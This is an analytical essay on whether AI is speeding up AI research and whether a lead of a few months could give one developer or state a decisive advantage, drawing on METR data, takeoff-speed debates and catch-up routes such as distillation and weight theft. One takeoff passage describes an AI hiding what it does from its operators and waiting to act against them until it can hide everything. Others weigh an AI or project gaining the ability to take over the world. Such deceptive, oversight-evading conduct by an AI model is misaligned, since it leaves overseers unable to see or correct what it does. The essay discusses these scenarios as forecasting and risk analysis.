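*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a developer with a three-month lead would have a model with about 1.8 times the follower's horizon.

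METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

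Even if time horizons were measured exactly, the same proportional increase would not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons up to about 2025 may have come from crossing this range. Today's best models are well past it, so this effect can't explain how fast their horizons are growing now.

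The larger gap is between tasks with checkable answers and the rest of research. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own specialty, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on a task whenever a program can check the answer. They have no such check for choosing a research direction, and a bad choice can waste months of experiments even if models write the code quickly.

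### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic number of the year is that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the models' *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options they are choosing among at each step, fell by 2% a year before the break and by 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would predict a slowdown.

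AI-driven research could produce a break like this, but so could a backlog of unused research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply everything its researchers had learned while also using far more computing power. The factor of seven would then compare an unusually slow period with an unusually fast one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation. It fits the date of the break well, and if it is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

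The test sample is also narrow, so a model trained on more code written in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily being better at anything else. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write programs.

OpenAI's loss departed from its trend, but two indices of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which can affect their test scores but not their loss. METR reviewed the note proposing this less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone tests the hypothesis, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss curve is poor evidence of any particular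 change in what the models can do.

### Is the loop sustaining itself?

A one-time improvement can make progress faster for a while. Suppose research effort triples every year, and then a new tool multiplies it by 3.5 overnight but never improves. Progress at first runs at 3.5 times its old pace. But discoveries depend on the total effort so far, and as that total grows, the extra effort makes less difference. After a year, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before the tool, and it keeps slowing towards the old rate. The average speed-up over that year is 1.9, the same as METR's figure for Anthropic. Distinguishing this case from one in which AI keeps adding more would require knowing how the pace changed within the year, and a handful of models provides little evidence of that.

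Cotra uses the same mechanism to argue that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. She expects it to grow further as models improve, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But a growing contribution doesn't prove that r is above 1, because research also speeds up, whatever the value of r, when AI takes over more of the work and people can concentrate on the rest. That effect can't continue once AI does all the work.

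The clearest evidence would come from a developer whose AI already did nearly all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. The developer would time each successive doubling of its software's efficiency. If the first doubling took two months, the next three would take about 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 months with r = 1.2, or 2.4, 2.8 and 3.4 months with r = 0.8. The second doubling alone might not be enough to distinguish the two cases, since they differ there by less than three weeks, but the gap of about two months at the fourth would be hard to miss.

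No developer meets those conditions yet, so for now one has to estimate r by comparing research effort with the progress it produces. If a developer's total research effort to date, counting people, AI and experiments, grows eightfold in a year and its software becomes sixteen times as efficient, r is about 1.3. If the software becomes only four times as efficient, r is about 0.7. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress but could not publish them. The effort is just as uncertain. Kwa's argument implies a gain in researchers' output somewhere above 2, while Anthropic's staff put it near 12. The higher figure would imply a lower r, and so be weaker evidence for an explosion, because Anthropic would have needed more effort to make the same progress.

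If every developer doubled its pace, nobody's lead would get longer, even if the doubling were sustained. If software efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, a three-month lead would make the leader 1.7 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.3 times, but the lead would still be three months. METR had this kind of access to only one company, so its figures don't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from the others. In nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, OpenAI sped up first and took the lead in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after it sped up a year later.

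## If takeoff is gradual, can a lead still be decisive?

AI could speed up AI research gradually without doing so for every developer, and a follower that is shut out of the speed-up may fall far behind even if progress never jumps. Many people who doubt that any developer could gain a decisive lead accept that AI is speeding up AI research, but they expect the speed-up to be gradual and to reach everyone, so that nobody gets far ahead.

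### Can one project outgrow the world?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build an AI able to improve its own code, and that this AI could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less. Sotala (2016) points out in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that the possibility of such a *hard takeoff* makes it much more important to get an AI's values right on the first try.

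Hanson replied that growth comes from many small innovations, and that any one firm invents very few of those it uses. An isolated project would have to develop all the knowledge it would otherwise borrow, while the rest of the world kept trading and copying. The Industrial Revolution made Britain rich, but other countries industrialized too.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes a claim often made by people who share Hanson's view, that a project could take over the world only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. In the paper's simple model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. If the rest of the world makes 900 discoveries a year and publishes them all, while one project makes 100 and keeps them secret, the project gains 1,000 a year and everyone else gains 900. The project therefore pulls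 ahead while making only a tenth of the discoveries. Its lead is still small after three years, because it has 300 discoveries that the others lack and they can make that many in four months.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that does almost as much for economic growth and military strength. On this view, many systems nearly as good will already exist by the time the leader has its best one.

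He also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At that rate, people would know something extraordinary was happening and would have some time to react before growth reached 100% a year.

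History mostly supports him. The research group AI Impacts looked for doublings of world output that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output estimates for those periods are very rough, but the exceptions fall in the millennia when farming was spreading, and anyone who expects AI to change the world as much as farming did could take them as a warning.

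In a line-by-line response to Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but saw no reason why a precursor with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the effect. He argued that none of the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes flew at even a fifth of the Flyer's speed, and that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also could think of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

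Christiano had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build things, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. Developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this replaced the one relevant precedent with an intuition. Christiano did concede one large exception to his pattern, nuclear weapons, which is especially relevant to an argument about military advantage.

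Yudkowsky's most useful point about leads is that gradual progress can cross thresholds where behavior changes sharply. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators would get caught if it acted against them, so it has reason to wait until it can hide everything. Rival states face similar thresholds. A country that can destroy 95% of its enemy's nuclear missiles still has to fear the other 5%. Where such a threshold exists, a leader slightly ahead in technology could dare to do far more than its rivals, even if the technology improved smoothly. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks that somebody could take over the world without a sudden step in anything, but considers it less likely.

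### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for doubting that a laboratory's lead would matter much. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI changes the world when people put it to use, which takes a long time however fast the research goes. They distinguish between new methods, the products companies build from them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work around the technology.

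The last of these is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their big steam engines with electric generators, and the results disappointed them. Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that it took 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power to any part of a factory, so the whole building could be organized around the assembly line. He thinks AI has barely begun this stage, even in software engineering. He also thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly produce the economic gains, so he rejects the idea that whichever country reaches some capability first will get them.

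Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length, gives evidence that AI is adopted slowly. It lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. It also cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though that use made up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan adds the example of self-driving cars, which have to learn from failures on real roads. Those failures take time to occur, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

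The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A company can use its new model for AI research the day it is built, even if a hospital may take twenty years to trust it. The scenario that worries the project requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly.

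Kapoor and Narayanan make an important exception for attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that someone who wants to do harm can skip the slow process of getting an organization to adopt a new technology. They have criminals and terrorists in mind, and they propose better defences in response. But a developer or state that wanted to use its lead against everyone else would be an attacker too. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a three-month lead would soon win its holder a large part of the world economy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the holder could use the lead as a weapon.

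### Continuous progress can be fast

If all this is right, a leader can't jump from ordinary to overwhelming while everyone else stands still. But everyone could speed up, with the leader staying a few months ahead.

"Gradual" can mean *continuous*, with no jumps, or *slow*, with enough time for people to respond. The AI Futures Project expects a very fast takeoff, even though it says its model contains no discontinuities. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

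Progress should be fastest near the end of a gradual takeoff, when AI does most of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses Tom Davidson's report, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, on how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's tentative median was about three years. Aggressive assumptions gave half a year and conservative ones gave sixteen years, but in no case did the change happen in a single jump.

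A worked case shows how much a short lead could come to matter in a takeoff that is both continuous and slow by Christiano's standard. Let technology advance at today's pace to begin with, and let the pace double every eighteen months. It then rises by about 0.13% a day, and nobody ever wakes up to a sudden change. If world output speeds up in step, it doubles over a four-year period that ends late in the sixth year, and the first one-year doubling starts some months after that, so Christiano's test counts this as a slow takeoff. The last column gives the value of a three-month lead, measured in years of progress at today's pace:

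| Years from the start | Pace (today = 1) | Value of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 years |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 years |
| 6 | 16 | 3.8 years |
| 9 | 64 | 15 years |
| 10.5 | 128 | 30 years |

The bottom row requires world output to double every ten weeks, and shortages of chips, energy or raw materials might well stop the acceleration long before then. If the pace levelled off at 16 times today's, a three-month lead would never be worth more than four years of progress at today's pace. The table's figures also depend on the leader keeping its three-month lead for a decade, which is a strong assumption.

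### Would thirty years be enough?

Kokotajlo begins his argument for decisive leads by imagining the whole of 1939 Germany sent back to 1910. He guesses that its edge over the rest of the world combined would be about the size of a 400-point rating advantage in chess. A player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. He thinks several leading powers of the last 300 years could likewise have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. By 1860, for example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete.

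At the time, Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this for the sake of argument. Thirty years of Industrial Revolution progress would then take 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo thought that even in Christiano's future, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world. Christiano granted that a major power might do this, and thought it would happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated.

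The example of the time-travelling Germany is weaker than it looks. An army of 1939 needed fuel, parts and raw materials that the trade and transport of 1910 could not have supplied, so it might have been unable to keep fighting once its stocks ran out. A leading AI company similarly depends on chips, electricity and equipment that it buys from others, who could refuse to sell.

The example also gives Germany a thirty-year lead in everything, including aircraft, tanks, factories, and people trained to use them. An AI company that gets ahead in research has better software, but its factories and equipment are no more advanced than its rivals'. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says it is quite plausible that automated research would soon leave human experts far behind, but leaves open whether enough brilliant AI workers could then produce science-fiction technologies in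 a couple of years. If research ran 100 times faster and factories only twice as fast, a three-month lead would put the leader 25 years ahead in designs and six months ahead in weapons. Kokotajlo's historical cases provide very little evidence about a war between two such sides.

Kokotajlo also has to explain why the leader's secrets would stay secret. England tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He answers that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they would still depend largely on people. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

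In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and live on money from investors or governments. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. By then, he writes, six months is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But the slogan he set out to accept puts progress at 10 to 100 times the old pace, which makes six months worth 5 to 50 years. His scenario therefore requires progress three times as fast as that.

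The followers might also join forces and shut the leader out of their shared research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That was reasonable in 2019, but it is less convincing if AI systems do most of the research, since a coalition can pool chips and models more easily than conversations. He also replied that a successful coalition is just another project, which might gain a decisive advantage itself. That may be true, but a broad coalition with such an advantage poses a different danger from a single company with one.

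### What sharing does to a lead

The most damaging objection came from Kokotajlo himself. He retracted his original argument after seeing that a growing lead in ideas need not be a growing lead in time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* also considers what happens when most discoveries are public, representing them as a strong wind that pushes both cars in his highway ramp analogy. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the first car's lead in distance grows a little, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

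The project with 100 secret discoveries a year shows why. After three years it was 300 discoveries ahead, which was a lead of four months. If everyone then works ten times as fast for a year, the rest of the world publishes 9,000 discoveries and the project makes another 1,000 in secret. Its lead grows to 1,300 discoveries, more than four times what it was, but the others could make that many in less than eight weeks at their new pace.

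Thirty years of progress at the old pace would be 27,000 discoveries. At 1,000 a year, the project needs about 27 years to hoard that many, and a takeoff would surely be over by then. If research runs at a hundred times the old pace, the project needs less than three years. If nobody published anything, the project's original lead would stay at four months, but at a hundred times the old pace, that lead would already equal about 33 years of progress at the old pace.

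So a leader needs either very fast progress or a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share. In the same simple model, that company needs seven years to get thirty years ahead if progress is ten times faster, and about eight months if it is a hundred times faster. His guess is therefore plausible if progress is close to a hundred times faster, but doubtful if it is closer to ten.

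Kokotajlo disagreed with a reader who suggested that the flaw affected only the details. He thought his main argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more that progress comes from many projects. He still felt that such an advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past, because spying and leaks would not keep up with the technology.

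### The forecasts against events up to late 2026

Christiano was right that weaker AI would be widely used first. In a survey of programmers cited by the AI Futures Project, 62% already used AI to help them code, well before Anthropic's models wrote most of the company's code. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and that speed-up began while people were still doing much of the research. There has been no overnight jump from ordinary software to superintelligence. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who allowed for impressive precursors and whose threshold, if it exists, may lie ahead.

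The economic half of Christiano's forecast has yet to come true. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept the journalist Derek Thompson's summary that GDP growth has so far been average and unemployment is below five percent. The bet on takeoff can't be settled until world output doubles in four years or in one. Steady growth also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that world output would stay on trend until the world abruptly ended.

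Yudkowsky and Narayanan both point to obstacles that delay a technology after it has been designed. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that designing a vaccine could take a day and that the rest of the time went on bureaucracy. Narayanan's example is the clinical trial, which often takes 10 to 15 years. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can get around such obstacles, while Narayanan thinks they will hold. Ordinary growth figures are consistent with both views, and will remain so until such an AI appears or fails to appear.

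Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI research have a mixed record. They predicted that AI would take over more and more of the work without any single moment when self-improvement began, and so far that has been right (the AI Futures Project had agreed with them). But in September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was asking an audience of researchers to suppose that a company achieved it within the year, and arguing that it would matter less than they thought. He and Kapoor had already acknowledged in the newsletter that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived.

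Kokotajlo's picture of companies going quiet is about half right. The leading developers keep many of their methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show, but they also sell access to powerful models, and Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing. Kokotajlo has since turned to trying to prevent the race. On a 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and security, he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan he co-wrote in which the United States and China are extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

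His central claim, that a lead of months could be worth decades of progress, remains untested. In the best measurement so far, one company is moving at about twice its former speed. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth about six months of ordinary progress.

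## Could rivals keep up with the leader?

Instead of discovering everything itself, a follower can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, train on its models' output, or steal the models outright. The faster it does these things, the shorter any lead will be. So far followers have stayed fairly close. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than fourteen.

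### How a follower catches up

Followers make some progress without the leader's help. Developers work on the same problems with similar tools, so they make many of the same discoveries independently. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. But in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho doubts that developers with few chips can invent more than those with many. Testing ideas takes computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Many of the biggest innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. A follower that relied only on its own discoveries would probably fall further behind.

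Published work helps rivals more. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. Leading developers now keep many of their best methods to themselves, but rivals still learn from each release that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved once one had shown it was possible. After a breakthrough, a developer can put its best people on one research direction instead of having to choose among many that might lead nowhere.

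People who change jobs bring unpublished details with them, such as which approaches failed. This can also happen across borders. Schneider and Mittelsteadt point out in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Dario Amodei started in the field at a Chinese firm's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. But staff also move towards the leader, which pays better, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If AI systems do more of the research, a person who leaves may know less about how it was done.

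A follower that knows a method still needs time to train a model with it. Ho supposes that a new training run takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy finished training methods.

Training on a rival's outputs, loosely called *distillation*, saves some of that work. The follower asks the leader's model questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), while researchers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with only about 4 billion. Larger copies perform better. R1 scored 71.5% on a hard science test, a copy of nearly the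 same size scored 62%, and the smallest copy scored 34%. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. It works only on models that the leader lets others use, and it is a poor way to overtake the leader.

Theft could be much quicker. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model at once. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, writing during the Biden administration, quote Amodei as saying that if a state made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority, "They would succeed." Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that the leading companies are still not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so.

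### Copying limits a lead

Suppose the follower takes D months to obtain and put to use anything the leader learns. The follower can then do today whatever the leader could do D months ago, so the leader is never more than D months ahead.

This holds however fast the leader's research goes. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If the two started level and nothing leaked, the Chinese company would be almost six months behind after a year, and the gap would still be growing. If each advance leaked after six months, the gap would stop growing when it reached six months, about three weeks into the second year.

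The limit on lead time also limits the capability ratio:

capability ratio ≤ 2^(D / doubling time)

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leader's time horizon is about 3.2 times that of a follower six months behind and about 1.8 times that of a follower three months behind. If the leader's model can do tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, the follower six months behind can do tasks that take about 8.5 hours, and the one three months behind can do tasks that take about 15.

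The same lag was worth less when progress was slower. IFP, a Washington think tank, uses an older estimate that horizons double roughly every seven months. The table compares that pace with the present one and with a pace twice as fast as the present one:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
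| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio if the lag stays the same. But the lag might shrink if AI research speeds up, because working out how a rival did something is also research. If AI doubled the pace of progress and also halved the time needed for copying, a six-month lag would become a three-month one and the ratio would still be 3.2. AI is already good at some work of this kind. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the model GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, and work out how to attack the users still waiting for them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. AI probably doesn't make it much faster to hire a rival's engineer or recruit a spy.

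Secrecy can lengthen the lag. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's report served a similar purpose. Governments can also help lengthen it, and IFP wants American agencies to help companies prevent distillation and to agree on standards for protecting weights. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes how the US government and American companies moved in November 2026 to cut off China's access to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. At the present pace, that would raise the ratio from between 1.8 and 3.2 to about 5.7. The nine-month figure is a commentator's estimate, though, and Epoch AI's average was already seven months.

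### Where developers stand in late 2026

The best public models of the two leading American companies seem to be weeks apart. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch index of general capability, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though GPT-6 Astra did not lead in software engineering. By December, Anthropic was ahead on its own version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on figures Jared Kaplan published.

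The scores of Anthropic's newest unreleased models rose 10.5 points between August and November, so a three-point gap is about four weeks of progress. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones. A single setback could delay a developer by more than four weeks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

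Open-weight models are further behind, but how far depends on the test. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In later studies, it found them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download models with similar abilities but without the same safeguards.

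These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Ho suspects that distilled models are especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

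Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimates for China are similar. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, because a model can match its rivals on well-known benchmarks but be worse at breaking into computers.

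The gap in computing power is much bigger. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, and Parrack estimates nine times. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips would fill them. They put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

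China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Unreleased models

Public rankings leave out the models that developers keep for themselves. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic had not released by early December. These models, from August, September and November, scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 respectively. The September model scored higher than any model Anthropic was selling in early December.

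The November model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is about two months of progress at the rate of the unreleased models. A follower seven months behind the best public model could therefore be about nine months behind Anthropic's best internal model, unless the follower also has a better model it hasn't released. At the current doubling time, those two extra months would raise the ratio from about 4 to about 5.7.

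OpenAI also has an unreleased model. It predicts OpenAI's own code better than GPT-6.2 Astra does, but Anthropic has no capability score for it. The two companies' pretraining losses can't be compared directly because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Nobody can tell from the published figures which company has the better model today.

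IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. That would make public rankings a worse measure of a company's lead at the time when the lead mattered most.

### Does self-improvement lock in a lead?

In Parker Whitfill's example, a follower uses the leader's GPT-8 to train GPT-9, which is a reason to doubt that recursive self-improvement would secure the leader's position. Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that the leader could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, by legal or technical means. The accusations of distillation suggest that a company's terms of use are not enough.

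The strongest reply is that the leader could keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell a weaker model, or limit how much each customer can use GPT-8. Such a limit could work even against a well-funded follower, because replacing a whole laboratory of researchers takes a huge number of copies of the model. The leader also gets GPT-8 first, so it will have been using it to work on GPT-9 for weeks or months before a follower can start. Whitfill's follower saves a lot of money, but it gets ahead only if the leader stops making progress or the follower makes better use of the same model.

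Leaders already withhold some models, as Anthropic does, but this gives them little advantage so far. The best model Anthropic sells is only about two months behind the best one it keeps, so a follower can pay for help that is nearly as good as the leader's. To widen that gap, the leader would have to give up income from its best models for much longer, while its closest American rival, a few weeks behind, could sell a comparable model to the same customers.

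Keeping a model off the market also does not protect it from theft. But a thief with fewer chips would catch up only temporarily. Parrack estimates that the American company's research is 1.9 times as fast as its rival's. At that speed, even if the rival stole everything, the company would regain a three-month lead in a little over six months, provided it could prevent a second theft.

### Chips or ideas?

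Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

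Horinger could probably manage a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s would need about five weeks, and Colossus 2 would need less than three days. Five weeks is optimistic, because Horinger probably has other customers and Huawei's software is less mature. Still, a lack of chips for one final run seems unlikely to be the reason Chinese developers are seven months behind.

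Rivals are more likely to lack the chips they need to work out what to train. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Better ideas may determine which developer has the best model in a given month, but a developer with more chips can test more ideas.

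Some ideas are also more useful to a developer with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A follower that copied the design but had only enough chips for small runs would gain little from it.

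How long a shortage of chips alone would hold a follower back depends on how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power for training, and must wait until today's best model can be matched with a tenth of the computing power. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, an older estimate, the wait is 25 months. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), it is 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least computing power, and estimates that the amount needed falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, the wait is between just under seven months and ten months.

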